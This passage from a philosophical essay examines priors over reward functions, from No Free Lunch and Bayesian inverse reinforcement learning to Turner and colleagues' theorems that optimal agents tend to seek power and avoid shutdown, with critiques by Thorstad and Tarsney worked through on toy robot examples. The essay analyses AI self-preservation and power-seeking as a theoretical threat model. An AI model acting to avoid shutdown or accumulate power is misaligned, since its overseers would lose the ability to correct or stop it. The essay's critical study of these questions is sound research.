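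Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over distributions raises the same question again, since we can ask why those distributions should have equal weight. Shackel made the same point about spreading credence over methods for drawing a chord. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He claimed that all algorithms are equivalent, so he has to justify the distribution that makes them so. He seems to have meant this distribution as a physical chance, and they see no reason to think that a chance process generates learning problems, let alone uniformly.

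In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) wrote that he uses a uniform distribution as a tool to prove the theorems and doesn't advocate it. He adds that showing the real distribution is non-uniform isn't enough to justify an algorithm, because that distribution might favour a different one. His example is *cross-validation*, in which a scientist sets some data aside and picks the method that predicts it best. Another scientist could pick the method that predicts it worst. Wolpert argues that we can't justify preferring the first approach, as almost everyone would, without an assumption about which functions we are likely to meet.

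This more modest claim is a good one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a similar claim that needs no uniform distribution: for every rule that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. This means that no rule works everywhere, but it doesn't mean that all rules are equally good. They think we should judge many standard methods relative to a model that the user supplies along with the data, so the user's assumption is explicit from the start.

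As a description of ignorance, though, the uniform distribution over functions is hard to defend. Someone who adopts it has no preference about any single value, but is certain that the values are unrelated. Someone who was merely unsure whether they are related would make very different predictions. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.99 that all sequences of tosses are equally likely and 0.01 that all numbers of heads are equally likely. The second hypothesis gives nine heads in a row a probability of 1/10, and the first gives it 1/512. After seeing nine heads, the person's credence in the second hypothesis is 0.34, and their credence in a tenth head is 0.64. It would have stayed at 1/2 only if they had started with no credence in the second hypothesis.

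Still, the 0.01 didn't come from the tosses. It might have come from experience with other coins, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that this only postpones the difficulty. If every series of learning problems is equally likely, we can learn nothing about the next problem from those we have already solved. Their example is an infinite population of creatures, each born with a random function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day, the creatures receive one number, and only those whose function returns that number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those numbers correctly, but only 1 in 19 would survive a test on a new number.

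Their solution is to start with a bias towards short computer programs. In *Solomonoff induction*, each program that could have produced the data gets a weight that halves with each extra binary digit of its length, and predictions are weighted averages over the programs. They see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this, although how far neural networks favour simple functions is a separate question. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* justifies a similar prior by applying the principle of indifference to programs instead of functions. It supposes that a program generated the function and that all programs on the list are equally likely.

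The choice of programming language matters, as the choice of vocabulary did for Carnap. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every prior is a preference for short descriptions in some language. They propose measuring length relative to the information we already have, so that a program is short if we can easily specify it using what we already know. They prove that a rival method can predict better only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. This is a strong reason to prefer their method to others that start with the same information, but it doesn't guarantee that the world will be predictable from what we know. Wolpert had already objected that earlier work of this kind simply assumes a particular prior.

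### Inferring rewards from choices

The host who knows nothing of his guest's tastes could watch what she chooses. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) treats it as updating a prior. They start with a probability distribution over reward functions, work out how probable the observed choices are under each function, and condition on those choices.

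They assume that an agent is more likely to choose an action the more total future reward it can lead to, given optimal choices afterwards. In a common version of this model, the odds of choosing one action over another are e raised to the power of the difference between their totals times a number that measures how reliably the agent chooses well. If the totals differ by 0.2, the agent picks the better action 73 per cent of the time when that number is 5 and 98 per cent of the time when it is 20.

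Ramachandran and Amir suggest that, without other information, we may use a prior that treats the rewards of different states as independent and gives each the same distribution, which they justify by maximum entropy. If we are completely agnostic, that distribution can be uniform between a minimum and a maximum value. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also suggests a uniform prior when we know only the range of the rewards.

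This treats rewards as the first person treated tosses. Suppose the host's region has a beach and a mountain village in the north, and another beach and village in the south. He treats his guest's rewards for the four places as independent and uniform between 0 and 1. He sees her choose the northern beach over the northern village. If she always picks what she likes better, the reward he expects her to get from the northern beach rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the reward he expects her to get from the northern village falls to 1/3. But his credence that she would prefer the southern beach to the southern village is still 1/2, and it would be even if he had watched her choose beaches over villages in a hundred other regions.

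We can learn more from longer trips, because a choice depends on all the rewards that the available actions could lead to. If she spends a day in the city to reach the coast, her choice is evidence about the rewards of both. Our beliefs about a state's reward stay at the prior only if that reward doesn't affect the probability of any observed choice.

This matters if someone wants to act on the agent's behalf. Ramachandran and Amir prove that we minimize expected loss by acting as if the true reward function were the average one under our updated credences. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, the average reward is 0 for every state we have no evidence about. We would therefore be indifferent between an unexplored room containing treasure and one containing a trap, even if we had seen the agent seek out treasure and avoid traps everywhere else.

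Ramachandran and Amir also consider independent priors that aren't uniform. One puts most rewards close to zero, and another puts them near the top and bottom of the range. These may describe typical problems better, but we still can't learn about one state's reward from another's.

To learn about one choice from another, we need a prior that links their rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows such links by defining the prior as a joint distribution over the rewards of any set of states and actions. Suppose the host has a credence of 1/2 that his guest cares only about landscape, so that both beaches have the same reward and both villages have the same reward. Otherwise, all four rewards are independent. When she chooses the northern beach over the northern village, his credence that she would prefer the southern beach to the southern village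 rises from 1/2 to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

But he could have linked the places differently. Suppose the northern beach and the southern village are cheap, and the other two places are expensive. If he has a credence of 1/2 that she cares only about price, the same choice gives him a credence of 3/4 that she would prefer the southern village. Her choice doesn't show which link is right. If he gives some credence to both, a trip on which the beach is the expensive option would help him decide between them. But he can't learn that she cares about something else, such as crowds, if his prior credence in that is zero.

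Ramachandran and Amir built a linked prior for adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in one feature are neighbours, and the researchers expect neighbours to have related rewards because a single feature may not matter, as when the door is locked but the agent already has the treasure chest. They used the Ising model, a formula from physics, with one setting for how strongly neighbours influence each other and another for the general level of reward.

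In a simplified version, each reward is either 1 or −1, and the coupling makes two neighbouring states e² (about 7.4) times as likely to match as to differ. If we learn that one state has a reward of 1, our credence that its only neighbour does too rises from 0.5 to 0.88, whereas without the coupling it would stay at 0.5.

For large or infinite state spaces, Qiao and Beling model the reward with a *Gaussian process* in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*. The model treats the rewards of any group of states as jointly normal, typically with a higher correlation between states that are more alike. Suppose two rooms have an average reward of 0, the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. Learning that the first room has a reward of 1 raises our expectation for the second to 0.8. (Such correlations also change the odds that a given action is best.) The correlation helps if rooms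 that look alike tend to be worth about the same. If the designer has built a trap to look like the treasure room, it leads us to expect 0.8 from the trap, whereas with independent rewards we would still expect 0.

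## Odds that an action is best when the reward function is unknown

If we have never seen an agent choose anything, we can't infer its rewards from its behaviour. We can still work out how likely a given action is to be the best one for it by adding up our credence in the reward functions under which that action is best.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study whether artificial agents with many different goals would tend to avoid shutdown and keep their options open. The model gives exact odds only after someone has chosen a list of states and a distribution over their rewards.

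### States, actions and optimal policies

Turner and colleagues use a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current state and the action.

Suppose a robot in a hall can either switch itself off permanently or enter a corridor. From the corridor it must go on to the kitchen, the study or the workshop, and it stays forever in the room of its choice. The robot can therefore choose from four lasting states, "off" and the three rooms.

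The agent receives a state's reward at every step it spends in that state. A robot that has switched itself off therefore still collects the off state's reward. Later rewards count for less if the *discount rate* is below 1. With a rate of 0.5, each step's reward counts half as much as the one before.

Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for off, 0.2 for the corridor, 0.9 for the kitchen and less than 0.9 for the other rooms. At a discount rate of 0.5, switching off gives 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 and so on, which adds up to 1.2. Going to the kitchen gives 0.2 for the corridor and then 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, which adds up to 1.1, so the robot does better by switching off. At a discount rate of 0.9, the totals are 6.0 for switching off and 8.3 for the kitchen, so the robot does better by going to the kitchen.

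A *policy* specifies an action for every state, and an *optimal policy* is one that no other policy does better than from any state. The optimality probability of switching off is the probability, under our reward distribution, that some optimal policy switches the robot off in the hall.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. For each function, they take the highest total reward the agent could get, subtract the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the result so that it stays bounded as the discount rate approaches 1.

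In their worked examples, each state's reward is independent of the others and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which they call the maximum-entropy distribution. Their main theorems cover many other distributions and use a separate argument about what happens when the rewards of different states are swapped.

With independent uniform rewards, the robot has a power of 1/2 once it is off, because it can collect only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the corridor, its power is the average of the highest of three rewards. Three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four gaps with the same average length, and the highest point is three gaps above 0, so it averages 3/4. With two rooms, the robot's power in the corridor would be 2/3.

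A state adds less to an agent's power if the agent can't stay in it. In an example from the paper, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state from which it must return at once. If the agent is very patient, its power is 7/12, which is between 1/2 and the 2/3 it would have if it could stay in either state.

An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be best. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. A house can produce these numbers. Suppose a very patient robot can go to the porch, where it can stay or continue to the landing, or it can go straight to the landing, which leads to a bedroom and a bathroom. The porch gives it access to three lasting states (the porch, the bedroom and the bathroom), and the landing to only two. But going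 through the porch wastes a step if the bedroom or the bathroom has the highest reward, so going there is best only if the porch itself has the highest reward.

### Why the odds are k to 1

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go somewhere from which it can reach k other lasting states. It doesn't discount future rewards, so it cares only about its long-run average reward, and rewards it receives along the way make no difference. It will choose whichever lasting state, including shutdown, has the highest reward.

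If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and shutdown has a reward of x, each of the k other states is worse with probability x, and all of them are worse with probability x^k. Averaging x^k over x from 0 to 1 gives a probability of 1/(k + 1) that shutdown is best, so the odds against shutdown being best are k to 1. For our robot, which has three rooms, the probability is 1/4 and the odds are 3 to 1.

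Suppose all k + 1 rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, which need not be uniform. Exact ties then have probability 0, and nothing distinguishes one state from another, so each is equally likely to be the best.

The odds therefore depend on the list of states and not on the scale we use for rewards, so one difficulty with continuous quantities doesn't arise here. If the square root of each reward is uniform instead of the reward itself, the robot's power falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when it is off and from 3/4 to 3/5 in the corridor. But the odds against switching off are still 3 to 1, because squaring doesn't change which of several positive numbers is the largest.

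The calculation is also not specific to shutdown. The kitchen, too, has a 1/4 probability of being the best state, so the odds against staying there are 3 to 1. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that patient agents tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay forever. For example, a robot that could stand still anywhere in a room would probably not choose the exact centre. Shutdown differs because it prevents the agent from reaching any other state, whereas a robot can cross the centre of a room on its way elsewhere.

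### Impatience, ties and unequal rewards

The k to 1 result assumes that the agent is patient. If our robot cares only about the next step, it compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, and each is equally likely to be higher. At discount rates between 0 and 1, it should switch off if the reward for being off is higher than a weighted average of the corridor's reward and the best room's reward, where the discount rate is the weight on the best room. If rewards are uniform, the corridor's reward averages 1/2 and the best room's averages 3/4, so the probability that switching off is best is 1/2 minus a quarter of the discount rate. The probability is 0.5 at a rate of 0, 0.375 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.275 at a rate of 0.9, and it approaches 0.25 as the rate approaches 1.

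These odds also depend on the rewards being continuous. Suppose each lasting state has a reward of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Switching off is then at least tied for best if its reward is 1, or if all four rewards are 0, so the probability is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. Going to the corridor is at least tied for best unless the off state has the only reward of 1, so the probability is 15/16. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because the actions often tie. An agent whose reward function ignores most differences between states would often have no reason to avoid shutdown.

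Finally, the rewards need to have the same distribution. Suppose each room's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, but the reward for being off is uniform between 0 and 2. Half the time, the reward for being off is above 1, so switching off is best. Otherwise, switching off is best with probability 1/4. Its overall probability of being best is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, so switching off is now more likely than not to be best.

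Turner and colleagues accept that we may have information of this kind. They think that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power in the environments they describe. They count the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function as prior information, but add that it may be hard to find functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

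### Merging and splitting the outcomes

Suppose we describe the robot's future with two states, "off" and "on", and give each an independent reward from the same continuous distribution. The probability that switching off is best is now 1/2, or odds of 1 to 1. As in the example of the spoon and the three balls, the answer depends on whether we count kinds of outcome or individual outcomes.

Grouping the three rooms as "on" changes the odds only if we also replace their three independent rewards with one. With three rewards, the best room has an average reward of 3/4 and beats being off three times out of four. A single reward has an average of only 1/2. Using a single reward is right if the robot's reward depends only on whether it is running, but if the reward depends on what the robot can do in each room, this ignores differences that affect its choice.

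We can also split the off state. Suppose the robot can switch itself off in thirty ways, each leading to a different lasting state with an independent reward. There are now thirty-three lasting states, and the probability that the best one is an off state is 30/33, or 10/11, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of switching off.

This result holds only if the robot can choose among the off states. If its off state is selected at random, the robot has to compare the average reward of the thirty off states with the reward of the best room. With uniform rewards, that average is nearly always close to 1/2, so switching off is best only if all three rooms have rewards below about 1/2. The probability of this is 0.13, which is lower than with a single off state. Having more possible outcomes makes an action more likely to be best only if the agent has some control over which one it gets.

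| How we describe the lasting states | Probability that switching off is best | Odds against switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Off, and on | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| Off, and three rooms | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| Thirty off states the robot can choose from, and three rooms | 0.91 | 1 to 10 |
| Thirty off states that chance chooses from, and three rooms | 0.13 | about 7 to 1 |

### The Dreamland example

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a split of this kind to criticise the argument that artificial agents would tend to avoid shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it gives the agent at least as many options as staying active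 does. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because we could tell our agents about Dreamland and they would go there. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he argues that defenders who make it can no longer rely on counting states. If a million dreams are worth no more to an agent than a single shutdown state, we can't learn much about its behaviour from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

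Turner accepts something close to the first option in *MDPs are not subjective*, a post that discusses the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost kills Pac-Man, the game enters a state that it can't leave. Turner grants that if there were really 5 googolplex such states, and reward functions could distinguish between them, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, but he denies that the game has that many.

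A defender could say the same about Dreamland. If rewards varied as much from dream to dream as they do between active states, most agents would go there. But nobody should expect rewards to vary like that, so building Dreamland wouldn't make us safe. This reply seems right, but a defender who gives it accepts Thorstad's point that giving every state an independent reward can be a mistake, and then has to explain why it isn't also a mistake for the active states.

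A plausible explanation is that the kitchen, the study and the workshop differ in ways that people care about when they build robots, such as whether there is a floor to clean or a person to help, while two dreams about sheep don't. If all the dreams have the same reward and the three rooms have independent ones, the odds against entering Dreamland are 3 to 1 again, however many dreams there are. So the second option shows that we can't work out the odds by counting states alone, not that agents would be willing to shut down. We also need to know how similar the states' rewards are.

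### Rewards that resemble each other

States can also have rewards that are similar but not identical. Suppose the robot can be off or in one of only two rooms, a kitchen and a study. The rewards for these three states are each normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two rooms' rewards have a correlation of r, and the reward for being off is independent of both.

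Switching off is best if its reward is higher than both the kitchen's and the study's. The probability of this is the probability that two differences, "off minus kitchen" and "off minus study", are both positive. Each difference has a variance of 2, because it combines two independent rewards that each have a variance of 1. The covariance of the differences is 1 + r, where the 1 comes from the off reward they share and the r from the correlation between the rooms' rewards. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of (1 + r)/2 between the differences.

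If we plot many pairs of these differences, they form an oval cloud centred on 0. We can rescale the plot so that the cloud is round. The region where both differences are positive then becomes a wedge with an angle of 90 degrees plus the arcsine of the correlation. Since the cloud is round, the probability is the wedge's share of a full turn. The probability that switching off is best is therefore

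1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2)/(2π),

with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation between the rooms | Probability that switching off is best | Odds against switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.449 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 to 1 |

With a correlation of 0, we get the k to 1 result for two rooms. With a correlation of 1, the rooms always have the same reward, so we get the same result as if we had merged them. Every row has the same list of states, but the effective number of options falls from two to one.

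The effect is larger when there are many states. With a hundred independent rooms, switching off is best about 1 per cent of the time, so the odds against it are 100 to 1. If the rewards of every pair of rooms have a correlation of 0.9, it is best about 28 per cent of the time, and the odds against it fall to about 2.5 to 1. Someone who counted the rooms but ignored this correlation would be far too confident that the robot would stay on.

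Correlation can also make switching off less likely to be best. Suppose the robot would do nothing in the kitchen, so the kitchen's reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the reward for being off, while the study's reward is independent of both. The study is then best with a probability of 0.449, and switching off and the kitchen each have a probability of 0.275. If every pair of states has the same correlation, whether it is 0.1 or 0.9, the probability for switching off is 1/3 again, because no state is more like one of its rivals than another.

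### Equal weight over rewards, rankings and actions

We could also apply the principle of indifference to reward vectors or to rankings of states, instead of to individual rewards. A *reward vector* is a list of numbers, one for each state. If we give equal weight to every reward vector with values between 0 and 1, the rewards are independent and uniform, and the probability that switching off is best for the robot with three rooms is 1/4. If we give equal weight to the twenty-four possible rankings of the robot's lasting states, six of them put "off" first, so the probability is again 1/4.

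When the agent has to take risks, the probability that an action is best can depend on the distribution of rewards as well as their ranking. Suppose the robot can switch itself off or go through a door that leads to the kitchen or the study with equal probability. Of the six rankings of these three states, two put "off" first, so the robot should switch off, and two put it last, so the robot should go through the door. The other two put it in the middle, and then the best action depends on how much better one room is and how much worse the other is. If the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, switching off is best with probability 1/2. This probability can be close to 1/3 if most rewards are close to 0 and a few are very high, because the chance of reaching the better room is then usually worth taking. If most rewards are high and a few are very low, the risk is usually not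 worth taking, and the probability that switching off is best can be close to 2/3.

Even when every state has the same reward distribution, the shape of that distribution can still affect the odds that a gamble is best, though not the odds that a particular state is best. Someone who only gives equal weight to each ranking of the states can't tell which gamble is best in a third of the cases.

Giving equal weight to the robot's actions is simpler but harder to defend. In the hall, the robot can switch itself off or go to the corridor, so each action would have a probability of 1/2 of being best. If we removed the corridor and gave each room its own door to the hall, there would be four actions, and switching off would have a probability of 1/4. If we instead kept the corridor and added a second, identical off button, switching off would have a probability of 2/3. Yet all that matters to a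 patient robot is which lasting states it can reach, and neither change affects that.

Counting policies has a similar problem. The robot has two choices in the hall and three in the corridor, which makes six policies. Three of them switch the robot off, because a policy specifies what the robot would do in the corridor even if it never goes there. This gives switching off a probability of 1/2, although the three policies lead to the same outcome.

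Reward vectors are a better place to start because the rewards determine which action is best. Huemer gave the same kind of reason for starting with the marble instead of the lamp. An extra off button doesn't change the result, because it leads to a state that already has a reward. But an extra off state does, so we still need a reason to prefer one list of states to another.

### Which facts could settle the count

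One objection to Turner and colleagues' model is that its list of states is arbitrary. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, another version of Turner's post, attributes this objection to a forum user called ofer. In ofer's example, a student records every action they take in a blog that nobody reads. If each state's description includes the blog, no two series of actions lead to the same state, and all states have equal power.

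The robot example shows why. Suppose a recorder in the house stores ten commands, each a 0 or a 1. The robot's first command determines whether it switches itself off, and the recorder stores the other nine even if the robot's body can no longer carry them out. Of the 1,024 possible records, 512 begin with the command to switch off. If the robot is patient and the reward for each final record is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, switching off is best with probability 1/2. The robot and the house are the same as before, but the odds against switching off being best have fallen from 3:1 to 1:1.

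Turner replies that we can't choose the states freely. An agent receives some encoding of its situation, such as a camera image or a game screen, and its actions have definite effects. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, these facts determine the states of the model. Whether the off state is one state or a million is therefore a factual question about what the agent can distinguish. Likewise, we should leave the recorder's record out of the states if the robot's reward can't depend on it.

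This is a good answer to someone who thinks we can pick any list we like, because it provides a fact about the world that favours one list, which was missing in the case of the box. But we need to know the agent's encoding to use it, and Turner accepts that we may be uncertain about this. To predict the behaviour of an agent that nobody has built yet, we would have to spread our credence over possible encodings, and the odds would depend on how we did so.

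Even if we know the encoding, the rewards of distinct states may not be independent. Two Pac-Man screens that differ by a single dot are different states, but many reward functions would give them nearly the same value. The encoding determines which differences between states can affect the reward, but not which ones do or how strongly.

We also need to know what the lasting states are before we draw conclusions from their number. In the version of Pac-Man that Turner and colleagues discuss, the game-over screen shows the final configuration, so dying in different ways leads to different lasting states. Pac-Man can reach thousands of lasting states by avoiding the nearest ghost, but some of these are later deaths. The large number of alternatives makes it unlikely that dying immediately is best, but it doesn't show that most reward functions favour staying alive for as long as possible.

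The odds also depend on the agent's abilities. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say the person has the power to win. They describe an environment in which an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, half of its actions lead to one lasting state and half to another. If it goes right, it has an enormous number of actions, and all but two lead to the same lasting state. The other two each lead to a different lasting state. An agent that knows everything has three options on the right and two on the left, so with independent rewards, going right is best with probability 3/5. An agent that learns by trial and error will probably never find the two rare actions. For that agent, the right offers only one option, and the best state it knows how to reach is on the left with probability 2/3. Turner and Tadepalli later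 extended the theory to agents that don't choose optimally.

We can therefore learn some of the facts we need by studying how the environment works and what the agent can do: which states last, which ones the agent can choose between, and which ones it knows how to reach. In our robot's case, switching off prevents it from reaching three rooms, and a second off button adds no new outcome.

To get odds of 3 to 1, we also need to know how the rewards came about. If an experimenter drew a separate random number for each of the four lasting states, the odds would be 3 to 1, and they would describe actual chances as well as our ignorance. If the experimenter instead drew one number for tiled floors, one for carpets and one for being off, and the kitchen and the workshop were both tiled, those two rooms would have the same reward and the odds would be 2 to 1. The floor plan is the same in both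 cases, so we couldn't find out which odds were right by studying the house. We would have to find out what the experimenter did or, for a trained system, what its training rewarded and what it learned from this.

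## What follows if outcomes are treated symmetrically

With three rooms, the odds against the robot switching off were 3 to 1 if every lasting state got its own random reward, and 2 to 1 if the two tiled rooms shared one. Someone who doesn't know how the rewards came about might try to assume only that nothing they know favours one outcome over another, leaving open whether the rewards are uniform or independent.

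Suppose a robot can end up in one of three lasting states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the study. We know the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, but not which state has which reward. There are six ways to assign them.

| Off | Kitchen | Study | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Off |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Off |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Study |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Study |

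If the six assignments are equally likely, switching off is best with probability 2/6. A reward distribution has *permutation invariance* if swapping the rewards of any two outcomes never changes its probabilities. Such a distribution must give all six assignments equal probability. Permutation invariance doesn't restrict how likely the values 3, 1 and 0 are compared with, say, 9, 8 and 2.

Permutation invariance is a weaker expression of ignorance than a uniform distribution. The rewards don't have to be spread evenly over a range, so squaring them all doesn't break the symmetry. They don't have to be independent either. In the table, if we learn that the kitchen has a reward of 3, we know that the study doesn't. If ties have probability 0, permutation invariance is still enough to make each of n outcomes best with probability 1/n. This is because swapping two outcomes turns every case in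 which the first is best into an equally likely case in which the second is best.

Permutation invariance still rules out some distributions. It excludes the one used by the experimenter who drew a single number for all tiled floors, because the two tiled rooms always had equal rewards but neither had to match the reward for being off. We also have to choose the list of outcomes before we can swap any of them.

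### From most permutations to probably

Turner and colleagues use permutations to make a claim about "most" reward functions without assuming a distribution over them. They compare one set of lasting outcomes that an agent could reach, such as the two rooms, with another, such as the off state. The first set contains a copy of the second if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first, as swapping "off" with "kitchen" does here. Their theorem applies to patient agents whose remaining options share no states with either set. If the first set contains a copy of the second, then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first set as favour the second.

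The proof pairs each permutation of the rewards in which switching off is strictly best with one in which the kitchen is best, by swapping the rewards for off and the kitchen. For example, 3 for off, 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study becomes 1 for off, 3 for the kitchen and 0 for the study. No two permutations give the same result when swapped, so those in which switching off is strictly best can't outnumber those in which a room is best.

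The pairing alone allows a tie. In our example, four assignments favour a room and two favour off, because each assignment that favours off can also be paired with another by swapping off with the study. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes later work with Tadepalli that puts a lower bound on the size of such majorities, and this bound grows with the amount of power at stake. The robot example shows how such a bound can arise. With k rooms, each assignment that favours off allows k swaps, and each swap produces a different assignment, so at least k times as many assignments favour a room as favour off.

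Counting permutations avoids the problem we met with the cube, where we had to spread weight neutrally over infinitely many possibilities. A single reward function has only finitely many permutations, so we can count them. If more permutations favor the rooms than the alternative for every reward function, we don't need to decide how much weight each set of permutations should get.

Turner and colleagues point out, however, that two comparisons can each hold for most permutations without both holding for most. Most permutations may give state A less power than state B, and most may give B less than state C, but if each comparison holds for 60 per cent of the permutations, both might hold together for only 20 per cent.

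The theorem also doesn't determine which permutation an agent will have. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a reward of 3 for being off, 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study. The robot will switch itself off, even though four of the six permutations favour a room. If we aren't certain what the engineer did, we might give credence 0.4 to each of the two assignments on which off is best and 0.05 to each of the other four. Our credence that switching off is best is then 0.8, and the theorem still holds.

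We therefore need a further premise to conclude that the robot will *probably* stay on, namely that each permutation is equally likely. This premise applies the principle of indifference, with the six assignments as the partition. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "most" weights each permutation equally, although some may be more likely than others to be specified in practice. If our distribution is permutation-invariant, all its permutations are the same distribution, and the theorem becomes an ordinary inequality between two probabilities.

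### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict about an agent from little more than symmetry. He replaces rewards collected over time with a utility function over final outcomes. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and each plan it could follow leads to a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent's position in the tree determines which lotteries it can choose from, and it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

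Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- *Symmetry* is permutation invariance, applied to utilities.
- *Regularity* requires a positive probability for every region of possible utility functions that has some volume, so that we don't exclude any kind of goal in advance.
- *Non-uniformity* gives probability 0 to valuing all outcomes equally, since an agent that did so would have no goals.

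He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or uniformly distributed. He asks whether an agent that has such a utility function and breaks ties at random tends to choose the position with more power. He calls the tendency weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose that position as the alternative, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. He counts a tendency only if it holds for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

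The answer depends on what "more power" means, and Tarsney considers four definitions. On the first, *inclusion*, the more powerful position offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. Suppose our traveller can have a ticket to the coast or a voucher for either the coast or the mountains. She takes the voucher if she prefers the mountains, and picks at random if she prefers the coast, since either option gets her there. So if she is never indifferent between the two places, she takes the voucher with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

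Tarsney's Proposition 1 shows that this tendency is always strict. Some utility function makes the extra lottery better than every lottery available from the weaker position. So does every sufficiently similar function, and regularity gives this group of functions a positive probability. No utility function makes the weaker position better, because every lottery available from it is also available from the stronger one.

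The second definition, *interiority*, requires the stronger position to extend the weaker one's lotteries in every direction. Suppose a draw will send the traveller to the coast, the mountains or the city with equal probability. In a stronger position, she could first move one percentage point of probability from any place to any other. Anyone who prefers one of the places to another would want to do this, and Proposition 2 shows that the tendency is absolute.

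She would even take risks to reach the better position. If the coast is worth 1 to her and the other places are worth 0, that position raises her expected utility from 0.333 to 0.343, so she should accept a risk of up to about 3 per cent of being sent straight to the city. If she could instead gain full control over her destination, she should accept a risk of up to 2/3.

These two definitions cover few real choices, because most actions close off something that another would have left open. The other two definitions therefore let us relabel the outcomes before comparing the lotteries. Under *permuted inclusion*, one position is stronger if it offers a relabelled version of everything the other does, and something more. Under *permuted interiority*, the stronger position must extend beyond the other's relabelled lotteries in every direction.

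An example from Tarsney, adapted here to our traveller, shows why relabelling weakens the result. The first position gives her the coast with probability 1/2, the mountains with 1/3 and the city with 1/6. The second lets her choose between two lotteries that also give the city 1/6. One gives the coast 1/3 and the mountains 1/2, and the other gives the coast 1/6 and the mountains 2/3. Swapping the labels "coast" and "mountains" turns the first position's lottery into one of the second's, so the second position is more powerful. But she will choose it only if she prefers the mountains to the coast, which by symmetry is as likely as the reverse. The extra lottery helps only people who would have chosen the second position without it.

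Proposition 3 accordingly finds only a weak tendency towards permuted inclusion, and Proposition 4 finds a strict one towards permuted interiority.

| Definition of more power | What the stronger position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other's lotteries and more | More likely to choose it |
| Interiority | All the other's lotteries, extended in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
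| Permuted inclusion | All the other's lotteries after relabelling, and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | All the other's lotteries after relabelling, extended in every direction | More likely to choose it |

"More likely" can mean very slightly more likely. Suppose one position gives the traveller the coast with probability 0.6, the mountains with 0.3 and the city with 0.1. The other swaps the probabilities of the coast and the mountains, but lets her move one percentage point of probability between any two places. The second position is more powerful by permuted interiority. She chooses it if she prefers the mountains to the coast, or if she prefers the coast by less than a thirtieth of the gap in utility between her best and worst places. If utilities are independent and uniform, these two cases have probabilities 1/2 and 1/90, so she chooses the more powerful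 position with probability of about 0.511.

### Is the result trivial?

These symmetry arguments are meant to test *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. Tarsney thinks inclusion captures part of this idea. An agent that is destroyed is left with a single lottery over what happens without it. If it survives, it could roughly reproduce that lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many options. Free information also removes no lotteries, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

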